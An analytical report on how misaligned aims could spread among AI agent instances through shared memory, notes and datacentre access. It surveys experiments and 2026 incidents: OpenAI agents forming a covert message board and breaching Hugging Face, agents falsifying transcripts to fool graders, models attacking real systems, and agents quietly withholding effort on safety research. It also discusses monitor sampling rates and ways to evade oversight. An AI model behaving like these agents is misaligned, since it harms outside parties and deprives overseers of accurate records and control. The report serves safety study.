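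The second agent's behaviour looks more like obedience to a standing order than like scheming. It often concealed the harmful action, leaving it out of its visible output in 53% of successful runs, but it did not reliably wait for a good opportunity. It attempted the action in 72% of runs where the opportunity was present and in 32% where it was absent or unsuitable. An agent that had made the goal its own would presumably avoid attempts that were unlikely to succeed and might expose it. The experiment also did not require the second agent to preserve the goal for a third, the step that matters most in Mallen's argument.

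Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could keep spreading through a chain of agents. Each agent talked to the next and then lost its context, keeping only its files. An exchange counted as a success only if the next agent saved the idea along with something likely to make it spread the idea again. The researchers bred texts that could survive ten such exchanges, and some carried harmful aims such as AI dominance over people. Agents that began with ordinary instructions therefore stored an aim and tried to pass it on, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a lasting goal.

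These agents were following texts that instructed them to do that, and the texts that lasted longest asked for word-for-word copies. When agents used their own words, the aim often faded even though some message continued to spread. In one chain, a call for AI rights turned into a vaguer promise to treat the next mind as real. Agents passed the text on 55% of the time when they had saved it in the file that supplied their standing instructions, compared with 17% for other files. Agents with work to do often focused on it and didn't spread the idea.

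In a team of six agents on a shared coding project, the aim of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their task and wrote programs to preserve the message, though seriously harmful actions were rare. In the chains, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the text.

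So far, experiments have produced lasting goals only with text that researchers designed or bred for the purpose, but agents lose track of their goals and copy bad examples under much more ordinary conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no sign that any had spread very successfully.

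## Why such access could make weaker models dangerous

Few of the agents in these experiments pursued an inherited goal with much skill. The ones Das and colleagues tested, for example, sometimes attempted a harmful action when they had no good opportunity. Such a model seems unlikely to deceive an AI company for months. But in the piece on risk reports for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests that it might not need to, and that misalignment that spreads during use could become dangerous at a lower level of ability than scheming that begins in training.

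### What each route requires

A model that is already scheming when training ends has to behave well whenever its developer might be testing it and still act on its aims after release. Mallen considers this a key bottleneck because the model has to do it reliably. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions and recognises any slip. A schemer that gave itself away once in 1,000 sessions would do so about ten times. To have an even chance of passing every test, it could slip no more than once in about 14,400 sessions.

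A model whose misalignment first appears during use had no misalignment to hide when the developer tested it. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 tests would probably miss the rare aim even if the model were very bad at deception.

The tests may also lack whatever triggers the aim. Mallen suggests that a model might consider an ambitious strategy only when it is clearly working in the real world, where it could obtain more computing power or start a rogue deployment worth having. The blogger thezvi similarly suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that context-dependent misalignment might appear only when "you have the leverage to gain a lot from doing this". A developer can imitate such leverage in a test, but the model may not believe it.

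| Stage | Scheming that begins in training | Misalignment that begins in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keep the aim while training rewards other behaviour | Nothing, because the aim does not exist yet |
| Tests before release | Behave well in almost every test | Nothing, as long as the tests do not trigger the aim |
| Start of misbehaviour | Judge when it is safe to act | One instance adopts the aim, by chance or because of its task |
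| Reaching other instances | Nothing, if the aim is in the weights they all share | Leave something that later instances read and act on |
| Avoiding notice in use | Hide the aim and the actions | Hide the actions, and keep reviewers from finding the text that carries the aim |

After release, the schemer has an easier task than a model whose aim began in one session, because other instances of the schemer probably share its aim already. An aim that began in one session has to reach other instances through some channel, where it may leave evidence. Mallen's claim about ability is therefore most convincing where an instance can easily influence later ones. Unmonitored memory and control of the datacentre both make such influence easier.

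Some of the spread might happen without planning. Researchers have found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even when the output seems unrelated to them. They call this subliminal learning. Mallen speculates that something similar could happen when an agent merely reads code written by a misaligned instance. In current models, Mallen expects traits that spread this way to be not very serious, or to lead to behaviour that people would notice.

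### One model in four situations

A coding agent at an AI company might program well but plan badly beyond a day's work and often leave traces of what it has done. In one session, it might adopt the aim from Mallen's AI welfare example and want the company to treat AIs better, whatever the company thinks.

Without either kind of access, the agent has one session to achieve this, because the next session starts without the aim. It would have to find a flaw in the company's security, exploit it and make a lasting change while a monitor reads its commands. It is much more likely to complain to the engineer, or to propose a change that a reviewer rejects.

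Unmonitored memory would let one instance of the agent leave a job unfinished for others to continue. One instance could record why the aim matters and another where the relevant files are, so no instance would need to make or remember a long plan. Accidental discoveries would also accumulate. Anthropic asked several models, including its internal Model 2, to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, and thezvi quotes the company as finding that the models did not mention the ones it was worried about. But an instance that came across such a weakness by chance could leave a note about it for all the others.

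The agent's actions would still have to pass the ordinary checks, so memory alone is best suited to slow harms such as withholding effort. Claude agents at Anthropic have already withheld effort in a mild way. The company had several of them share a notebook while they looked for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August assessment, one agent accepted that this was legitimate research but was uneasy about it. It decided to polish existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and to record this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same.

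The automatic scores looked normal throughout. After three days, someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents had written their reasons in plain text, and the first agent's unease was arguably reasonable, so this was not a plot. But the refusal spread because nobody was reading the notebook, and it took no special permissions or skill at deception.

If the agent instead has control of the datacentre but no memory, it can do great damage within one session. It could delete training runs or weaken access controls without hacking anything, because its permissions already allow this. A careless agent might mostly break things, as the one on Shlegeris's desktop computer did. Administrator rights make an agent's mistakes more damaging, but they don't give it the judgement it would need to deceive technical staff for a month.

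An agent with datacentre control but no memory probably wouldn't lack memory for long. If it controls the servers that store notes or assemble prompts, it can create its own memory by writing to later sessions. It would be much harder for an agent with only memory to gain administrator control.

With both datacentre access and unmonitored memory, later instances could inherit an earlier instance's permissions as well as its plan. Mistakes would also matter less, because an instance could alter the record of a failed attempt and leave a note on what to do differently.

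An example with invented numbers shows how much access and memory could help an agent. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to achieve its aim if it has to obtain its own access, and five if it already has access. It succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Without memory, a failed step ends the plan, because no later instance knows about the plan. With memory, staff notice half of the failures and stop the plan, but after the other half a later instance reads the notes and tries again. The chance of completing a step before staff intervene is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

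| Access | Steps | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 80% | 1% |
| Unmonitored memory | 20 | 89% | 9% |
| Datacentre control | 5 | 80% | 33% |
| Both | 5 | 89% | 55% |

Without either kind of access, a model would have to succeed at each step about 97% of the time to match the 55% in the bottom row. In this illustration, the access raises the model's overall chance of success as much as cutting its failure rate per step from 20% to 3% would.

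The calculation assumes that a later instance is always willing to continue, but many of the second agents in the experiments by Das and colleagues did not carry out the inherited goal. It also treats the steps as independent and equally hard. One difficult step, such as deceiving an attentive engineer, could stop a weak model however few steps remained.

### Access that people grant

An agent needs fewer steps to cause damage if someone has already given it the necessary permissions. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations increasingly give AI models such permissions and should treat these models as they treat staff with security clearance. Insider risk, as they define it, arises when an insider with authorised access causes damage, intentionally or not.

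Insiders can do harm without having to break in. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's technology department. He had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and used it to deny the city administrative control over parts of the network. An agent with root access to a datacentre would be in much the same position.

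The memorandum is about government, where access is growing quickly. GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks. These permissions fall well short of control over a datacentre, but models receive them as part of their work, regardless of their skill at hacking.

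Agents without memory are an exception to Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They point out that some human insiders hid their actions for decades, but those people had to remember what they had done and what they had told colleagues. An instance that loses everything at the end of a session can't keep up a deception like that. The comparison is much closer when the agent has notes that nobody reads.

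They also acknowledge that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not mean models will behave the same way in use. But their definition of insider risk includes accidents, which have already happened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes agents working outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

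### How control of infrastructure feeds on itself

Although each instance of a current model responds only to the input it receives, Mallen argues that manipulating the prompt or the inference server might be enough to make many of a company's instances misaligned. An instance that had started a rogue deployment could move on to other systems inside the company and covertly change the requests, memory files and standing instructions that other instances receive.

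An AI with datacentre access could also tamper with the inference servers. Mallen's example is a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. This would not change the stored weights or leave a suspicious note for a reviewer to find.

Control of one machine could lead to control of others. Suppose an instance can alter only one team's notes. Agents on that team read the altered notes and begin to work towards the instance's aim. One of them has permission to edit the standing instructions for a whole department, and changes them to promote that aim. Many more agents now share it, including some that maintain the monitoring software, so the first instance can get the monitoring changed without breaking into the servers that run it.

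This loop would affect every term in the earlier branching model, where each case produces R = k × q × (1 − d) new ones. More sessions read a department's standing instructions than one team's notes, so k rises. An instance that can hide text from reviewers lowers d, the share they catch. The chance that a reader adopts the goal, q, may also rise. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents passed a text on about 3.2 times as often when they had saved it with their standing instructions as when it was saved elsewhere. If q rose in the same proportion, an R of 0.8 would become about 2.6, and the problem would grow instead of dying out.

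Each new instance in the loop also adds a chance of discovery, because it might refuse and warn a person or another agent. Warnings sharply reduced copying in several of Vaid's experiments. An instance would have to control the channels for these warnings before many others had read its text, which takes some planning even with administrator rights.

Getting a first foothold is another obstacle. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The study concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly start minimal rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Mallen interprets the recent signs similarly and expects this kind of spread to become plausible soon. Sandboxes and code reviews should make it harder for an agent to move between systems, but they help less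 as AIs get better at finding flaws.

### How well current models hide and hack

Covert capabilities are the skills a model needs to pursue a hidden aim unnoticed. SHADE-Arena, one of the tests Anthropic uses to measure them, instructs a model to complete both legitimate work and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of the company's results from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time when it could reason at length. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 1%.

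These rates measure ability rather than inclination, because the models were told to attempt the side tasks. Failures also include side tasks that the model botched without being noticed, so a 5% success rate does not mean that the monitor caught the other 95%. At a 4.5% success rate, about 15 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Many instances sharing an aim through memory could easily make that many attempts. The low rate therefore protects a developer only if the monitor catches an early failure and staff trace it to the shared aim before other instances try.

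Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists reasons for doubt, including that these abilities might be stronger than the company believes or change suddenly as models grow. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as tests.

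Models are getting better at concealment. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. But Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of the model engaging in long-term strategic deception or evading oversight.

A training mistake may have contributed to the earlier rise. Anthropic found that the programs grading its models could sometimes see the models' private reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a high grade. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* puts the share of such cases at up to 5.1% for Mythos Preview in affected training batches, compared with 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing bad behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. But it was also more capable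 in general, so the mistake may not be the cause.

Hacking ability has advanced much faster. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had undergone a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

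AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a public user could do with them. No defenders were working to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore shows that these models can break into a well-built network, but gives little evidence of whether they could do it unnoticed.

The AI security company Irregular found a large improvement too, but with clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

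| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. On a separate test of complete attacks, where the model has to plan and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

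Being given access matters most for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not have broken into AISI's network but could use administrator rights if someone gave them to it. GPT-6.2 Astra might be able to get that access on its own. For the strongest models, poor concealment and planning now look like bigger obstacles than a lack of hacking skill. Unmonitored memory could partly make up for poor planning, and control of the machines that keep the logs would reduce the need for concealment.

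### Whether unreliable agents would get caught

Anthropic relied on these weaknesses when it assessed Mythos Preview. It thought unmonitored planning might produce ways around its security, but that this was "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence" the model usually showed. Mallen largely agrees that current models are too unreliable, and too bad at stealth and long-term planning, for such spread to be likely.

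Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents which recently hacked other companies left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in the logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent with writable memory could leave many notes in that time, and stopping the run would not remove them.

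How soon a clumsy agent gets caught also depends on where it works. Outside the most common agent scaffolds, one of Anthropic's monitors checks only 5% of outputs that show both reasoning and tool use, according to ai.rud.is. If the monitor flagged every bad action it checked, an agent would have about an even chance of being caught after 14 bad actions. At the 0.2% rate for other internal traffic, it would take nearly 350.

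Mallen's main reply is that poor planning and poor stealth will probably soon stop being a barrier. Rein adds that the evidence helps only if the agent cannot interfere with it, and recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' work as critical to security. An agent with root access to those systems would need far less stealth than SHADE-Arena requires, because it could delete the traces it left.

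A developer might also argue that if earlier models never spread misalignment during use, a slightly more capable model in a similar setting probably won't either. Mallen finds this reasonable when recent deployments resemble the next one, but notes that greater ability is what would make the spread possible. A developer could therefore see no failures over years of improving models and still learn little about the first model able to spread misalignment.

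Mallen also doubted that the record would stay clean, citing Grok's "MechaHitler" period and milder examples that Greenblatt had seen in his own work with Claude. The shared notebook at Anthropic is better evidence than Grok, because a decision that one instance wrote down clearly changed what later instances did. It still falls well short of adversarial spread, because none of those agents tried to gain power and the episode ended when a person read the notes.

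Another argument for calm is that an instance doesn't choose when a misaligned aim will occur to it, so most attempts to spread one should come at bad moments, and people would catch some of them and be warned. This argument fails if, as Mallen suspects, instances mainly try when they have a good opportunity. An instance that cares only about its current task cannot wait, so it may take bigger risks and get caught more often. Developers could then see mostly failures caused by short-term aims, while instances with long-term aims hold back. thezvi similarly expects that a model might be able to do something harmful long before it judges the attempt worth the risk.

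Waiting for a good opportunity is a skill too, and current models have little of it. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's August evidence includes poor results on acting selectively. The agents that Das and colleagues tested responded somewhat to opportunity, but they also made many hopeless attempts. For now, a developer can probably expect some early warnings from failed attempts, if someone checks the places where they appear.

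## What happened when agents had more access than intended

Early warnings appeared in the summer of 2026, and developers overlooked some of them for weeks. Agents attacked companies unrelated to their work, deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster and quietly did less research than their developer had asked for. Some had more access than intended, while others used ordinary access in unapproved ways. In several cases, text that one agent had written changed what another did.

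### The message board at OpenAI

The largest incident began with a note that one agent left for others in May 2026. OpenAI was training several research models on tasks in sandboxes, where many agents had no internet access and were supposed to work alone, but could install software from a shared repository. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that on 12 May an agent left a note in the repository asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that found such notes often realised that they could use the repository to work together. It became an improvised message board, which gave the agents a shared memory they were not supposed to have.

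Agents also used the board to widen their access. Some found ways to reach the internet and posted them for the others. By 26 June, agents had administrator rights over the repository.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June that responders traced to the board, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the repository. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents' messages mattered. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests, and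 by 8 July agents had built a new board.

Erasing the notes failed because the agents still had access to a shared service and their weights still inclined them to use it. Training had apparently strengthened this inclination. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. It believes the habit came from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together.

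Developers are unlikely to give up that kind of training. Hugging Face, the company that the agents went on to attack, hosts AI models, datasets, and message boards where people can send their agents to collaborate. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that OpenAI's agents had worked together, because the whole industry is moving in this direction, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

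### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests that resumed in July included ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of what followed.

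Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The agents on the board sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

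On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran them on dozens of servers, gained root access to one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. Another agent had already broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and kept access to it for use in later attacks.

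From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Of all the incidents, this came closest to Shlegeris's story of an AI taking over its datacentre. But the cluster supported the virtual machines that agents work in, so it was more like an execution server than an inference server.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect it to the breach. Fortune concludes that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI began to stop the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected, but it quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its main training runs.

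### Why so many agents joined in

Most agents that found the board had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. The experts who built the test suspected that a few tasks were impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models came to the same conclusion, which seems to have motivated them to cheat.

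The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving anything. But they had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the text. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the text was obtained, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' scores.

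Much of this behaviour would be hard to explain if each agent had cared only about its own score. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder gave it a file of research, and the new agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

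This complicates Mallen's argument that long-term goals spread best because an instance with a short-term goal gains nothing from recruiting others. These agents had a short-term goal, but hundreds of them had it at the same time, so they could benefit from one another's work. Some volunteers may also have thought they had nothing to lose. One recruiter told an agent that the agent's score was already beyond saving, but that its experiment could save hundreds of others.

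More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents took part because they expected the research into cheating to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

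Warnings slowed the cheating in Vaid's experiments, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence that any agent here tried to report or stop the others.

The shared project outlasted individual agents, but activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the morning of 12 July. By then many runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and the agents had learned little that would help them fool the grader. Agents that wanted lasting control of the company's servers would have had good reason to continue.

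Some agents also tampered with the record of their work. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale. Where agents explained this in their reasoning, they wanted to fool the automated grader and did not mention people. But people rely on the same transcripts, so a record falsified for a better score can mislead them too. The agents showed little interest in altering the reasoning itself, which probably made the investigation much easier.

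### Assumptions that survived the evidence

Later in July, agents that AISI was testing also acted against outsiders, but this time the testers had given them internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute turns off some safety filters and allows access to the open internet to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to figures quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

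In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented support for the change, but it had chosen the wrong project. Willison (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

These runs were long enough to need compaction, and the summaries seem to have carried mistaken assumptions from one stretch of work to the next. The unapproved behaviour continued through several compactions. Agents in separate runs also worked together through shared material on GitHub, a code-hosting website, which gave them a second form of memory that did not depend on any one run. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

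Anthropic has studied more closely how such an assumption can last. In four incidents, its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic describes seven runs in all, each with one instance working for roughly 10 to 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most people install software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
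- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they often wrote that they were. It later decided that it had trusted their statements too much. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

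The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh instances of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system. A long history can therefore mislead an agent even before compaction condenses it, which supports Mallen's suggestion that a second copy without the agent's memories review its actions.

Such a reviewer would also have to be careful with the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning, which mistakenly assumed that the environment was simulated.

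The other models did not persist in a false belief in the same way. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic found three of the incidents only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

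### Agents that nobody was monitoring

According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on one of the company's sensitive clusters. Old instructions led that agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster without having to break in. Staff discovered these agents only because of the damage.

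In this case, instructions that nobody had revisited stayed in place and affected new agents much as a bad note in a memory file would, although no agent needed a misaligned aim to follow them. If Anthropic is right that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, the episode was an ordinary mistake by an agent with too much access, and it isn't evidence of a lasting goal or excessive persistence.

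Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all work on such clusters. thezvi contrasts the episode with fiction, in which an AI needs an elaborate way to escape, and expects other mistakes this simple. An agent with hostile aims could have used the same access without deleting anything people would miss.

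### A refusal that spread through a notebook

The Anthropic agents that copied a refusal from their shared notebook had no special access, and the only direct harm was slower research until someone read the notebook three days later. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company was more troubled that agents had held back on safety work without people realising, and that this behaviour had spread from one agent to another. Such behaviour would be much harder to discover if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

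thezvi is less inclined to blame the model. Anthropic had asked it to invent new ways of making models misaligned, which could do real harm in the wrong hands, and thezvi is not sure that a developer should want a model that always goes along with such a request. thezvi agrees that silently doing worse work is dangerous, but argues that a model must be free to refuse openly if its developer wants it to stop refusing in secret. On this reading, the failure lay mainly in the process, and perhaps in a lack of trust between the model and the company.

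Copying explains this case better than any other. The later agents may have come to share the first one's objection, or may only have continued an established practice. The notebook stored whatever an agent wrote, so it could have carried a hostile plan just as easily as an ethical objection. However, the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the agents might have been less willing to act on a hostile plan.

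In the "MechaHitler" episode, Grok posted antisemitic and racist messages for several hours while doing what xAI had built it to do, which was to read X and reply in public. The episode is weaker evidence of copying between agents, because users' posts could explain it without any influence from earlier instances. Grok's own posts could also have reinforced the pattern if it read them again. The harm was that hateful messages reached the public, and no monitoring was needed to see them.

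### Goals, persistence and copying

| Case | Access | What persisted | Time before discovery | Harm | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Shared repository, then the internet and administrator rights | Messages, methods and credentials on a shared board | 68 days from the first note to the alert that ended it, though some staff saw signs earlier | Private data taken, servers compromised at both companies | Persistence and copying, with a shared goal that lasted for days |
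| AISI's tests | Internet, given on purpose | Assumptions in summaries, shared material on GitHub | About three days | None known | Persistence, perhaps with some copying |
| Anthropic's tests | Internet, left open by mistake | Assumptions within one session | Up to about seven months | User data taken, records deleted, malicious software on 15 systems | Persistence |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agents | Sensitive cluster, without permission checks | Old instructions | Until people noticed the damage | Many jobs deleted | Probably a mistake |
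| Anthropic's notebook | Shared notebook | A decision to withhold effort | Three days | Slower safety research | Copying |
| Grok | Reading and posting on X | Public posts | Visible from the start | Hateful messages in public | Possibly copying |

None of these cases clearly involves a goal that instances deliberately preserve for the long term, like the one in Mallen's story about AI welfare. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest. OpenAI names four causes: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that the group might find useful. An AI that wanted power would do this too, but the group seems to have wanted the credentials and access mainly to beat a test.

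The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm", which makes them sound more united than they were. OpenAI describes them getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause. Ahmed (2026) asks in *‘Going rogue’* whether it is time to stop describing faulty models as if they were people, and worries that the metaphors writers use to explain AI risk may add to the problem.

Anthropic blames its own four incidents on the agents' biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. It regards the incidents as severe examples of faults it already knew about.

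Training may explain much of this recklessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that an unusually large share of misaligned behaviour comes from flawed training tasks, where cheating is possible or is the only way to pass. To test this, researchers trained a model in 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as extreme in the cybersecurity simulations. If flawed tasks are the main cause, many instances could behave alike without reading one another's notes, because they would all have learned the same habit.

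Outside critics mostly agree that the agents were too persistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds that models at both OpenAI and Anthropic kept pursuing a goal after their own reasoning had identified a problem. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

thezvi does not find this diagnosis reassuring. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, which after the cybersecurity incidents raised the risk from "very low" to "low", concentrates on intentional harm. Most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, and it included damage to the training process on which safety research depends. An agent that wants only to pass a test can therefore cause some of the same harm as one with a plan to sabotage that research.

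The way these incidents came to light is also discouraging, given that most of the agents involved were making little effort to hide from people. Hugging Face made its announcement before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents. People found the agents on Anthropic's cluster because jobs were missing, and someone opened the notebook because progress was slow. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the event. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 runs and that the company did not notice until it went back to look.

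## How developers argue that these limits still hold

Of the five developers that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research compared in 2026, only Anthropic had explicitly discussed whether misalignment could spread between instances during use. In its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that people would probably notice if a bad aim or a complex plan spread widely. It rated the overall risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models".

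### The argument from watched channels

Anthropic accepts that an instance of Mythos Preview working in Claude Code could come across information that makes it misaligned, and that it might then try to pass its aims to other sessions. The instance can do this by pushing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on social media for it. All these channels carry text, and either automated monitors or employees doing their ordinary work read it.

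The instance would need to pass material to other instances without these readers noticing. It could send the unusual text that had made it misaligned, in the hope that the others would react the same way, or a plan with steps for different instances and signals to coordinate them. Anthropic reasons that if a large piece of such material reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one human operator or AI control researcher would probably come across it. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to a single long session, where compaction carries material forward.

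Anthropic also expects a first attempt to go badly for the model. It considers two outcomes likely: the material attracts attention without spreading far enough to do harm, or it spreads and causes misbehaviour that is easy to detect.

The argument depends on several conditions, and Anthropic concedes exceptions to most of them.

| Condition | Anthropic's reason for accepting it | Exception it concedes |
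|---|---|---|
| Readers can understand the text | The model does not seem to encode its reasoning, and recent models struggle to write ciphers that a monitor could not decode | Some text might still be impossible to interpret |
| Someone watches the channels | Monitors and employees read code and messages | Models might find unwatched channels, and agents on the open internet face less monitoring |
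| The attack takes days | Staff need time to come across the material | A fast attack could finish first |
| Staff can repair the damage | They can reverse many harms if they find them reasonably quickly | Some actions are irreversible |
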